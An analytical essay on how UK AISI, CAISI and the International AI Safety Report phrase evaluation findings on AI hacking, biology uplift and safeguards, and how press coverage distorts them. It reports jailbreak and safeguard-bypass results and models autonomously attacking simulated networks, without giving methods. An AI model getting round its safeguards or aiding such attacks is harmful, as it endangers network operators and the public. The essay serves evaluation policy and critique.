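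The decision rule suggests using bright lines and case-by-case judgment where the mistakes of each do the least harm. A bright line suits steps such as an outside test or a 30-day preview, because a false alarm there does little harm and a crude measure is good enough, so even training compute or loss could serve. Blocking a useful model does a lot of harm, so before blocking any model a regulator should consider everything, including what attackers could get elsewhere.

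That judgement still needs limits. Before testing begins, the regulator should write down which results would lead it to block the model and how much worse it considers clearing a dangerous model than blocking a safe one. If it later departs from that plan, it should have to publish its reasons, even if the test itself must stay secret.

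## How the UK and US government institutes word their reports

A regulator that planned in this way would still need test results, which in Britain and the United States would probably come from UK AISI and CAISI. Both institutes publish detailed findings about what models can do, but they have been slower to recommend how to act on them.

### The joint reports of 2024

In late 2024 the two bodies, then called the UK and US AI Safety Institutes, jointly tested two models before their release. In November, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They tested its abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and tried to break its safeguards. In December, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported on the same abilities in OpenAI's o1, but not on its safeguards. The version of o1 they received lacked some of the protections planned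 for the public release.

Near the start of both reports, the institutes wrote that their results don't indicate whether a model is "safe or appropriate for release", so neither companies nor critics can cite the reports as taking a position for or against release. The institutes also called their work a "partial assessment" of capabilities "at a particular point in time", so their findings cover only the versions they tested. They expected users to find ways to draw out more of the models' capabilities than their tests had.

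The statements that sound most like conclusions compare each model with others already on sale. US AISI and UK AISI wrote in their public summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, that o1 was largely "on par with the reference models", except for some extra ability in code-breaking challenges. Yet they had warned in the technical report that their comparison "cannot provide a reliable comparison of capabilities". "On par" is also reassuring only if the reference models were harmless. One of them was the upgraded Sonnet, and a month earlier the institutes had declined to judge whether it was safe.

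The figures also need careful reading. In one part of the December report, o1 solves 46% of "apprentice-level" hacking tasks, the same as the best reference model, but in another part and in the public summary it solves 36%. The difference is only about one task, because there were 13 tasks at this level. Comparing scores across reports is more likely to mislead. The upgraded Sonnet scored 36% at this level in November and 46% in December, though both times the institutes described the test set as 47 challenges. A change in the software around the model or in the number of attempts might explain the increase. An official who compared Sonnet's November score with o1's 36% in December would think the models were equal, although Sonnet scored higher than o1 in the December test.

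The error bars could also mislead, because they show one standard error instead of the more familiar 95% interval. o1 solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges, plus or minus 8 points. The 95% interval would be about twice as wide, from 29% to 61%.

OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, and the institutes published their results on 18 December. In between, the public could read in OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) that the two governments had tested the model, but not what they had found. Readers could easily take this to mean that the governments had approved the model.

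US AISI and UK AISI were blunter about the model's safeguards in their *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, reporting that testers could "routinely" get around them. They added that this finding was consistent with research on other AI systems and wasn't enough by itself to determine the model's risks.

The institutes gave no overall verdict, but others then did. *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, found "significant shortcomings" in both biology and safeguards, which it said raised "alarming questions". That description fits the safeguards result well but the biology result poorly. Without extra tools, Sonnet did significantly worse than human experts on all but one set of biology questions. With tools, it beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences.

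### Advice for possible victims

The institutes ended their 2024 summaries with plans for more research and a request for feedback from scientists. By April 2026, UK AISI was also writing for potential targets of cyberattacks. In its post on Claude Mythos Preview, AISI followed the results with sections on their implications and on "What organisations should do now". It recommended regular security updates, strong access controls and thorough logging, and referred readers to the NCSC's Cyber Essentials scheme.

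This kind of advice applies however often Mythos Preview succeeds, and whether or not Anthropic releases it, because a company should install its updates in any case. But the wording becomes looser as the post goes on. AISI first limits its claim to small, weakly defended networks that somebody has already given the model access to, then says in the advice that the model "can exploit systems with weak security posture". The change matters little to a network manager, but a minister who reads only the advice will take away a broader claim.

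In July, AISI presented the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare. It also gave prices, which help in judging who could afford an attack. A full-length run on one of its cyber ranges cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the cheaper model didn't get as far.

UK AISI has recently begun to address developers directly. *Updates on AISI's work* lists a post from 12 October 2026 on the technical practices that AI companies most urgently need. The institute proposes to develop these practices with industry because it can't impose them.

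### CAISI on Chinese models

CAISI's reports on Chinese models have a different purpose. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and assess the state of international competition in AI. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, a September 2025 announcement from CAISI's parent agency, NIST, covers both tasks. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, and the announcement discusses hacking ability, price, safeguards, political censorship and download numbers.

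Some of these findings are useful to a security official. For example, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when evaluators used a common technique for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. Other findings concern commercial or political questions, such as how often a model repeats inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives. When all of them appear under "shortcomings and risks", a reader may think a less capable model is more dangerous. Weaker safeguards do make a model more dangerous, but being worse at hacking makes it less so.

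The price finding is also narrower than its heading, which states that DeepSeek's models cost more than comparable American ones. The finding is that one American model cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model.

In 2024 the institutes wrote that their comparisons were not an endorsement of any system. In the DeepSeek announcement, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the evaluation clearly showed that "American AI dominates". The trade publication MeriTalk then reported his words as the finding in *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*. Budd (2026), a US senator, cited the announcement rather than the technical evaluation in a footnote to a June letter about the country's capacity to evaluate AI. He sent copies of the letter to three cabinet secretaries and the director of the NSA.

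CAISI's later reports on Chinese models are drier. In December 2025, CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, the most capable Chinese model so far but still behind the leading American ones. It again reported hacking scores on the same page as findings on censorship and downloads. It also wrote that the model improved on earlier open-weight models, although in its own table OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss scores higher on one of the two hacking tests, 49.5% to 40%.

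CAISI's May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro does not quote a politician or include a section on censorship. CAISI explains that it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results. It found that the model was cheaper to run than a comparable American one on five of seven benchmarks, an inconvenient result for a body with its mandate. Its main finding is that V4 Pro "lags behind the frontier by about 8 months", whereas DeepSeek's own figures had implied a lag of about two months.

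To calculate the lag, CAISI gives each model a capability level, θ, and each task a difficulty level, δ. It assumes that:

*chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))*

CAISI estimates model capability and task difficulty on the same scale, choosing the levels that best fit the results. A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its capability. CAISI then looks for the date when American models had reached the Chinese model's level. It gives equal weight to five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Hacking thus has only a fifth of the weight in the "8 months" figure, and the gap varies greatly between fields. V4 Pro scored 32% on CAISI's hacking benchmark, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5, but 97% on one of the mathematics tests, compared with 100%.

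UK AISI tested the same model on hacking alone. On short tasks, the model performed about as well as a closed model released five months earlier. On a longer cyber range, it did worse than one released seven months earlier, which puts it more than seven months behind. CAISI's combined figure was about eight months. Somebody deciding how quickly to patch a network needs the hacking figures, while CAISI's figure is more useful for judging how China is doing in AI overall.

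### Kimi K3 and the word "capable"

UK AISI and CAISI worked together again on Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and published a preliminary assessment on 23 July 2026, days before the company planned to release the weights. They began with a comparison, writing that Kimi K3 performed "significantly below" the newest leading models. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It never achieved the most serious kind of exploit in 41 tasks involving flaws in Chrome's software, while the best models averaged 20.

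Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, a result reported at the end of the detailed section but missing from the key findings. The institutes concluded that the model was "capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone directed it and gave it network access.

Apart from omitting "at least", this is almost the same sentence that AISI used for Mythos Preview in April, although Mythos Preview had succeeded three times as often. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The institutes reported the number of attempts and listed the defences missing from the test range, so a careful reader can work out that "capable" is a weak claim here.

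The institutes also reported that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to develop exploits or attack networks. This and the release of the weights make the single success more important than its position in the report suggests, because anyone able to run the model could try ten times.

Journalists emphasized different parts of the assessment. The Decoder's headline was *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, while TechInformed's was *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Both are accurate, but the first could reassure an official concerned about competition with China, while the second should worry one responsible for hospital networks.

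### One finding in four versions

The British government published UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025 together with a blog post, a press release and a factsheet. All four mention safeguards. The report describes two tests on leading systems released six months apart. In each, AISI's experts looked for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse, meaning a method of getting a model to answer many kinds of forbidden request on that subject. They found one both times, but the second search took about 40 times as long.

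| Version | Wording | What has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Report | "10 minutes" for the first system, "over 7 hours" for the second | |
| Blog post | "40x increase in time required to find biological misuse jailbreaks between two models" | The actual times, in the text |
| Press release | "from minutes to several hours between model generations", a "roughly 40-fold improvement" | Biology, and the fact that there were only two systems |
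| Factsheet | Findings "are used to strengthen model safeguards" | Any result |

Right after the finding, AISI writes in the report that a novice would probably need far longer than its experts. In the blog post, UK AISI warns after the figure that "this progress is not universal" and that safeguards differ by company and type of request.

The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, first warns that every system remains vulnerable and that protection varies between companies, then says "huge strides are being made". Its phrase "between model generations" makes a comparison of two systems sound like a general trend. The word "improvement" is also misleading, because AISI measured how long an expert took to find an attack. Once found, the attacks worked about equally well on both systems, so a criminal who obtained a finished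 attack could skip the seven hours of searching, at least until the company fixed the weakness. CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards 'improving' as systems advance* repeated both "huge strides" and "model generations".

Two other sentences in the press release changed AISI's findings more seriously. AISI had reported, without giving a comparison group, that novices with a language model can succeed at hard lab tasks. The government wrote that models help non-experts succeed at lab work "that would previously have been out of reach", which only a comparison could show. AISI also wrote that expert hacking tasks typically need more than ten years' experience, but the press release said "up to 10 years".

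The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) contains almost no facts about models and mostly describes the report's purpose and what the government is doing. In it, the government promises an authoritative picture of what AI systems "can and cannot currently do", but AISI had acknowledged that it may generally underestimate what models can do. An official who wanted something short would have been better off reading the blog post. To its credit, the government stated in the press release that the report was neither a forecast nor an assessment of real-world risk.

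### Why the institutes hold back

The institutes are cautious partly because companies could refuse to renew the agreements that give them early access to closed models. AISI's director wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) that developers keep working with the institute because its evaluations are rigorous and grounded in real risks. Developers also get free help from the institutes. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how both bodies tested several versions of the company's jailbreak defences before release and found weaknesses for it to fix.

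In 2024 the institutes showed their initial findings to the developer before release. This gives a company time to correct mistakes and repair safeguards, and doesn't necessarily let the company change the text. But if an institute publicly called a model unfit for release, the developer might delay giving it access to the next one. CAISI has used its bluntest language about DeepSeek, whose models it can download without asking. CAISI's political mandate may explain the tone just as well, but an institute is freer to criticise a company whose cooperation it doesn't need.

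The risk of revealing hazardous details also limits what the institutes report. In both 2024 reports, UK AISI stated only that it was "not publishing its findings" on biology "at this time". That protects sensitive information, but readers can't tell whether the institute found anything worrying.

Some officials learn more than the published text contains, but a member of parliament or a hospital regulator has to rely on it. Until the trends report, UK AISI had mostly shared its results within government and with AI companies, and Beaumont describes briefings and crisis exercises with national security staff.

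### Whether a testing body should give verdicts

One reasonable criticism of the 2024 reports is that they gave officials nothing to act on. If o1 had solved 65% of the public hacking challenges instead of 45%, the same disclaimer would have applied, and a minister could not have learned from the summary whether the difference mattered. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), France's national institute for AI evaluation has since advised evaluators to avoid this problem by working out in advance who will use a result and which results would change what those users do next.

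The defence for not calling a model "safe" is that the institutes measured capability, which is only one part of a release decision. A verdict of "safe" could also become wrong within weeks if somebody found a better jailbreak, and by then the company would have used the verdict in its advertising.

This is a good reason for a testing body not to rule on releases, but it doesn't justify leaving the results unexplained. AISI's sentence about weakly defended networks shows that a testing body can explain what a result means without deciding what a company may sell. The sentence specifies a target and the conditions, so a network manager can check whether they apply. It is less useful to a minister who has to decide about a release without an agreed threshold.

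### What the institutes' network has agreed

The two institutes belong to a network of ten members, which also includes Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. The network's original name referred to AI safety institutes, but it is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name fits the institutes' preference for measuring rather than judging.

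In February 2026 the members published eight points of consensus, set out in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. In several points about reporting, they agreed that evaluators should describe each evaluation separately, including how they drew out the model's abilities. Evaluators who use results to support claims about the real world should state their reasons and uncertainties explicitly. They should also make the main findings understandable to policymakers without leaving out technical detail. The members didn't agree on how flexible report templates should be or how much to disclose about dangerous capabilities.

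UK AISI and NIST described even the international network's consensus document differently. UK AISI presented it as a step towards trust and shared understanding. NIST wrote in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that CAISI takes part to "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

Canada's institute has given the most practical advice on reporting. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends stating the purpose of a test, the exact model and settings, the limitations, and any relationship between the evaluator and the developer. It also recommends confidence intervals in almost every case. For hazardous material, it suggests separate versions for the public, trusted bodies and the developer.

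The network's first formal guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), followed in July. It covers choosing, running and debugging tests that a computer can mark. It does not cover uplift trials, tests of safeguards, tests of AI agents or "the interpretation of results". The members plan to focus particularly on agents next, which would cover most hacking evaluations.

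## How the International AI Safety Report condensed the evidence for governments

Most governments have no testing institute, and the network's first guidance doesn't cover interpretation, so many officials need someone else to interpret the evidence for them. The best-known attempt to do this is the International AI Safety Report. World leaders asked for it at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England, the British government commissioned it, and UK AISI houses the secretariat. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the report.

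The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* appeared in 2024. The first full edition, Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report* (2025), followed in January 2025, and the second, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in February 2026. For the second edition, 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of an advisory panel. The panel comments on drafts, but a writing team of more than 30 people decides what goes in and makes no specific policy recommendations.

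Bengio and colleagues wrote that safeguards were improving but still had significant limitations. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* went further, telling readers that existing safety practices "are insufficient". That judgment depends on how much risk is acceptable, which Bengio and colleagues left for governments to decide.

The 2026 edition has about 150 pages before the references. These include a three-page executive summary and a one-page list of key developments, and each section on a particular risk opens with a box of key information. A single finding can therefore appear in four or five wordings, which don't always agree, before a journalist sees it.

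### Better than the experts' plans, 72% of the time

The January 2025 edition reports that evaluators rated a model's plans above experts' plans 72% of the time, a figure that comes from OpenAI's testing of o1.

A rating like this ranks one plan against another, but it doesn't show whether either would work, since both could contain a fatal mistake. In Anthropic's later trial of Claude Opus 4, even the much better plans contained critical failures.

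The percentage also doesn't show how much better the model's plans were. If the quality of both sets of plans followed bell curves with the same spread, a 72% win rate would put the average model plan about 0.8 standard deviations above the average expert plan. That would be a clear lead, but both sets of plans could still be poor.

Quoting the 72% alone leaves out the test conditions, such as who the experts were, how long they had, what the evaluators looked for and whether the model's safeguards were on. This would probably mislead an official, because "better than the experts" is easy to mistake for "good enough to work".

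The 72% figure is missing from the biology passages of the two later texts, an update in October 2025 and the 2026 edition. The most prominent number there is 94%, the share of virologists whom o3 outscored on the Virology Capabilities Test. The difference between the two numbers doesn't measure progress, because 72% is a share of comparisons won and 94% is a share of people outscored. An official who remembered the earlier figure might still think that models had improved from 72% to 94%.

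### "Could not exclude the possibility"

According to the executive summary of the 2026 edition, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they "could not exclude the possibility" that the models "could assist novices" in developing biological or chemical weapons. In the press release, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the companies' tests "could not rule out" that the new models might "meaningfully help" novices, and the sentence mentions only biological weapons.

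The press release took its changed wording almost exactly from the edition's own list of key developments. "Exclude" and "rule out" mean the same thing, and Bengio and colleagues use both. The important difference is that the press release includes the word "meaningfully" and the executive summary does not. A good textbook could assist a novice a little, and no test could rule out that a chatbot might do so too. Without "meaningfully", the sentence would be true of almost any model, so the press release is more precise than the executive summary on this point.

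Both versions omit that OpenAI and Anthropic had no definitive evidence that their models had the ability. Bengio and colleagues report this, but in a box in the biology section. Both versions also merge different decisions. OpenAI and Anthropic acted on inconclusive results, as described earlier, whereas Google DeepMind acted because its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model had set off an early warning for chemical and biological risk. That warning was a positive finding, but it didn't show that the model was over the threshold. An official reading either version would correctly understand that the companies were being cautious, but wouldn't learn what their tests had found.

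The press office changed the meaning of a sentence about programming. The list of key developments says AI agents can "reliably" complete some tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, while the press release says AI systems can complete some tasks that take "multiple hours". Both can be true, because models succeed less often on longer tasks, and the October update gives a figure of over two hours for a 50% success rate. But the press release doesn't mention a success rate, so an official who read only the press release would think the models several times more capable than an official who read the list would.

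### 77% of whose flaws?

The executive summary of the 2026 edition also states that in one competition "an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities present in real software", but most of this statement needs correcting.

The competition was the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. In the final, seven teams' systems had about 143 hours to find and repair software flaws without human help. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that the software came from 24 real open-source projects, including the network tool Wireshark and several programs used in health care, but that the organisers planted most of the flaws themselves. They created new flaws modelled on old ones so that the AI models couldn't have seen the answers in training. Planting flaws also allowed the results to be given as a percentage, since nobody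 knows how many flaws ordinary software contains.

The 77% was the combined result of all seven systems. DARPA first counted 54 flaws found out of 70 planted. According to an editor's note in its *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), DARPA later corrected the number planted to 63, which raises the share to 86%. No single system can have found all 54, because only the system from the company Trail of Bits found one particular flaw, and that system stopped working partway through the final while others kept scoring.

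An early account by the ACTION AI Institute, whose work one of the finalists had built on, correctly credited the seven systems together. The trade publication ComplexDiscovery (2026), reporting on the 2026 edition, credited a single agent. The change from seven systems to one agent had happened by October 2025.

| Text | Wording | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| ACTION AI Institute | "collectively, the seven finalist systems identified 77% of synthetic vulnerabilities" | Nothing, apart from the uncorrected total |
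| October 2025 update | "one AI system identified 77% of synthetic software vulnerabilities" | Seven systems have become one |
| 2026 edition, main text | "77% of the vulnerabilities introduced by the competition organisers" | Still one system, but clear about who planted the flaws |
| 2026 edition, key information | "77% of vulnerabilities in real software" | The planting has gone, and a ranking has appeared |
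| 2026 edition, executive summary | "77% of the vulnerabilities present in real software" | The planting and the ranking have both gone |

The ranking in the fourth row is a separate mistake. In that version, finding 77% of the flaws placed the agent in the top 5% of more than 400 mostly human teams, but DARPA's competition had 42 teams in the semifinal and only AI systems in the final. The ranking matches the hacking contest that Petrov and Volkov describe, which had 403 registered teams, so Bengio and colleagues appear to have merged two competitions. The press office kept the top 5% and dropped the 77%, so its version doesn't combine the two results.

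None of these versions includes a baseline for comparison. Zhang and colleagues supply one by running ordinary fuzzing, an automated method that feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until something crashes. Fuzzing alone found 34 of the 63 flaws, though under ideal conditions, because the researchers aimed it only at parts of the software they knew to be vulnerable. The finalists' systems found 22 flaws that fuzzing missed, which Zhang and colleagues attribute mainly to language models. AI therefore added a lot, but much less than either 77% or 86% suggests. The organisers deliberately made some of the flaws easy to find, because they wanted to test how well the systems repaired them.

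The 2026 edition also omits the repairs, mentioning only the flaws found, in a section about cyberattacks. DARPA set up the competition to help defenders, and the systems fixed 43 of the planted flaws. Bengio and colleagues had reported the repair rate beside the 77% detection rate in October.

This is the most misleading of the four sentences. An official who read it in the executive summary could reasonably think that one AI program would find three-quarters of the flaws in any software the ministry uses. The same competition produced better evidence on that question, because the systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these, and Zhang and colleagues counted 25. Neither count can be turned into a percentage, which may be why the less relevant figure was repeated more widely.

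### 23% of the best biological tools

The fourth sentence is about specialised AI tools trained on biological data, such as protein design tools. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Webster and colleagues, which found that 23% of the highest-performing tools had high misuse potential and that 61.5% of those were fully open source.

Bengio and colleagues don't give the number of tools, but the percentages offer a clue. The smallest whole numbers that produce 61.5% are 8 out of 13, and 13 is 23% of 56 or 57. If those are the numbers, the worrying group consists of eight tools. That count would be more useful to an official than either percentage, because somebody could examine eight tools.

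The 61.5% figure also partly reflects how misuse potential was rated. The rating took into account how easily people could get a tool, so open tools were more likely to be rated high.

Neither the executive summary nor the press release includes the 23% figure, but a briefing by Aryamehr Fattahi for the British organisation BISI, also titled *International AI Safety Report 2026*, lists it among the critical findings. The briefing says that 23% of high-performing tools have "misuse potential", rather than "high" misuse potential. Almost any protein design tool could be misused somehow, so this wording wrongly implies that more than three-quarters of these tools are harmless.

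Neither wording makes a comparison, such as with what a skilled biologist could do without the tool. Both also omit that AI-generated designs often fail and need laboratory testing, which an attacker would have to do too, though Bengio and colleagues explain this elsewhere in the section. The date matters because developers keep releasing new tools, and the share may already have changed. An official who read the whole section would be only slightly misled, but the briefing's version doesn't indicate that the figure comes from rating a few dozen tools.

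### How the wording moved between October and February

The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) published in October is the First Key Update, one of two short supplements to the January edition. Comparing it with the 2026 edition shows how the report's position changed in four months.

| Subject | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons | AI systems "could soon assist users" to develop biological weapons | AI systems "can provide information" about biological and chemical weapons |
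| Virology test | Models do better than "94% of tested subject experts" | A model "outperformed 94% of domain experts" |
| Use by attackers | AI companies report that criminal and state-linked groups use their models | There is "strong evidence" that such groups do |
| Attacks without human help | "significant weaknesses" in carrying out full attacks | AI systems "cannot yet execute them autonomously" |

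On biology, the International AI Safety Report moved from a forecast in October to a statement about the present in February, but it also narrowed the claim from helping to develop a weapon to providing information about one. The October version called the evidence that AI could help limited and contested. The February version expressed more confidence that AI can provide the information, and more of its doubt concerned how far material barriers still hold attackers back. An official who noticed only the change from "could soon" to "can" would overestimate how much had happened.

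The October update is inconsistent about biological threats. Its key information section says AI capabilities are already "uplifting both biological and cyber threats", but its biology section says only that they could soon help.

Dropping "tested" in the second row is a small but unhelpful change. The 94% applies to the virologists who took the test, but without that word it sounds like it applies to all virologists.

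The 2026 edition also adds evidence on biology from Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4, which had 8 to 10 participants in each group and asked them to write plans. Bengio and colleagues call it a "real-world uplift study" in which AI gave "substantial assistance". They acknowledge that the tasks were stand-ins for the real thing, and later say that larger studies are needed. But they discount earlier studies partly for their small samples, even though OpenAI's 2024 experiment had larger groups, of 25. Active Site's laboratory trial, with 153 participants, came out the same month as the edition, too late to be included.

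The claims about hacking became more confident in both directions. "Strong evidence" of use by attackers is fair, since by then Anthropic had reported an intrusion in which its models did 80–90% of the work. "Cannot yet" is harder to defend. According to the main text, nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack in the real world, and AI systems were unreliable over long sequences of steps. That supports "have not been seen to" better than "cannot". Two months later, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which sometimes took over AISI's simulated company network by itself. The network had no defenders, so this didn't disprove the claim about real attacks, but an official still relying on "cannot yet" in May would have been badly prepared.

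### What the format gets right

The report's main text tells officials more about the limits and sources of the evidence than a press release can. Each section on a risk has a passage on evidence gaps, including the admission, discussed earlier, that biological evaluations could be wrong in either direction. The report also puts an asterisk beside every source published by an AI company and every preprint with at least half its authors from such companies. The asterisks show, for example, that the account of why developers added safeguards relies on the developers' own documents. The executive summary has no references, so people who read only that don't see the asterisks.

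The section on cyberattacks has a table that separates capability from observed harm unusually well. For each kind of attack, it lists the trend, what attackers have demonstrably done with AI, and how much AI probably contributed. For example, one security company reported that ransomware attacks on industrial organisations had risen by 87% in a year, but Bengio and colleagues judge that AI's contribution to this kind of attack was limited and probably secondary to other causes.

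The International AI Safety Report is less careful outside the table. Its key information says it is uncertain whether AI has increased the overall scale and severity of attacks, but a few pages later the report says AI "is contributing to observed increases in attack speed and scale". The first statement fits the evidence better because, as the report explains, incident reports rarely show what caused a trend.

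The updates between editions are another strength. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that a single annual report couldn't keep up with AI's progress. The October update covered capabilities and risks, and a second update on 25 November covered safeguards and risk management, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025). Officials could therefore learn about the safeguards on Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent months before the next full edition.

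The 2026 edition, which uses evidence published before December 2025, apparently hasn't been updated. The closest thing to an update came from the UN's scientific panel on AI, a separate body that Bengio co-chairs. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) describes the panel's first findings, published on 1 July, which cover topics from farming and child safety to security. In the press release, Bengio said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI won't cause catastrophic harm as it becomes more capable. This has the same weakness as "cannot rule out", because it is true whether the chance of catastrophe is one in three or one in a million, and governments would respond very differently to each.

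## Writing a claim that keeps its meaning

Many misleading sentences about AI evaluations were accurate until a rewrite removed a single fact, such as who had planted the software flaws or whether the safeguards were on. A short sentence can't include every fact, but its writer can decide in advance which ones to drop last. The table lists the most important facts first. The order is a judgement based on how badly people have misread claims that lacked each one.

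| Element | What a reader is likely to assume without it |
|---|---|
| The model and its safeguards | The finding applies to the product on sale today |
| The task | The model did, or helped with, the real thing |
| The comparator | Nobody could have done it without the model |
| The result and its uncertainty | The effect is large and certain, or there is none |
| The direction of likely error | The score is the model's limit |
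| The threat pathway | Success at this task is enough to cause harm |
| The date for the next check | The finding will stay true |

The first three determine what the claim is about, so a sentence that omits them can be false even if its number is right. The direction of error is often "probably too low" because many scores are lower bounds, but leaked answers or an easy setting can make a score too high. The threat pathway ranks lower because only a claim about risk needs it, not one about capability or uplift. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that evaluation results alone cannot express risk. The date comes last because the model's name already gives a rough idea of it.

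### What the existing guidance asks for

The most detailed guidance is *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the 2025 standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations. It sets out 28 criteria in six groups, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Five groups cover the test itself: the threat it relates to, how graders marked it, how testers drew out the model's best performance, the model's score, and what testers compared that score with. Developers can leave out hazardous details if an independent body sees them and vouches for the work.

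The sixth group is about interpreting the results, and it matters most to officials. It asks developers to:

- state their conclusion about the model's abilities and risk, and explain how much each piece of evidence contributed to it;
- state which results would have changed that conclusion, and whether they had put this on record before testing;
- predict how the model's performance might improve over the next three to six months, and over 12 to 24 months if they will release the weights;
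- report how long the safety team had to consider the results before release;
- describe any notable disagreements and how they dealt with them.

The second request addresses Stein-Perlman's complaint that companies rarely explain what would change their minds. In STREAM's sample text, an imaginary developer tells UK AISI and CAISI in advance that it will raise a model's risk rating if at least three of five conditions hold, one of which is an uplift of at least 30 percentage points among novices. A developer can meet the request about disagreements in a few sentences, and those sentences could be very informative. In another sample, three of eight team members dispute the company's interpretation of the risk, and an official who knew that would read "medium risk" differently.

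STREAM's 28 criteria apply only to how a test is reported, so a developer could meet all of them while describing a poor test. The first version also covers only benchmarks (sets of test questions or tasks), not uplift trials or red-teaming. Ministers are unlikely to read answers to 28 criteria, but the standard is useful for the detailed document behind a claim, which a specialist can use to check whether the claim is a fair summary.

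Wei wants evaluators to tie results to a threshold and a possible response. He also wants them to test capabilities that policymakers care about and can act on, for example through export controls or the Biological Weapons Convention, even if other capabilities are more worrying in isolation. The drawback is that officials would hear less about dangers they weren't already worried about.

CSIS offers the best list for the threat pathway, in an article by Carter Musheno, an intern there. An evaluation should identify:

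1. what harm it has in mind, and what would count as reaching it;
2. who the attacker is, and what that attacker already has;
3. which obstacle the model lowers or takes away;
4. whether an attack becomes faster, bigger, more dependable, easier to hide or possible with less skill;
5. what people would still have to do themselves, and which physical barriers are left;
6. whether defenders could use the same ability.

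Musheno uses "distance to harm" to mean what remains between the attacker and the outcome. Neither STREAM nor Wei includes the sixth question, whose answer can change the decision in a field like hacking. The six questions don't cover the model's safeguards, the uncertainty or a date, although Musheno separately asks evaluators to disclose limitations and agencies to require repeat tests.

### How published reports measure up

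*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* checks the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM. At least one report fully met eight of the 23 criteria, but the reports met another eight only partly at best and the remaining seven not at all. Even the best-documented individual evaluations at least partly met only 11 of 23 applicable criteria in the Opus 4 report and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report. None of the reports specified which results would have changed the company's conclusion.

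The companies wrote these reports before STREAM existed, so they couldn't have followed it. But the reviewers, who had helped write STREAM, chose three of the most detailed reports available, so a typical report at the time was probably worse.

The review also shows that an omission can change how readers interpret a result. On the version of the Virology Capabilities Test that requires selecting every right answer, o3 scored 44% and the older o1 scored 35%. OpenAI reported scores from an easier version with one right answer per question. Both models scored 59% on that version, which looks like no progress.

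Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When the reviewers added human experts' scores, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. The reviewers acknowledge a flaw in this comparison, which is that the humans took a harder version of the virology test than the model did.

The problem extends beyond biology. *Evaluation Cards* covers about 100,000 published results, most of them from ordinary benchmarks. About 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one organisation had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time. An official who sees a single unexplained score therefore has good reason to ask who produced it and how.

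### One result, from table to one-line answer

The following example is invented. A company wants to publish the weights of Model Q, and an official must advise the government on whether to object. Evaluators randomly assigned 180 people without laboratory experience to three groups and gave them eight hours to write a protocol for recovering a harmless virus.

| Group | Feasible protocols | Success rate | Average time |
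|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 12 of 60 | 20% | 7.1 hours |
| Internet and Model Q, safeguards on | 14 of 60 | 23% | 6.9 hours |
| Internet and Model Q, safeguards off | 27 of 60 | 45% | 6.2 hours |

The technical finding could read:

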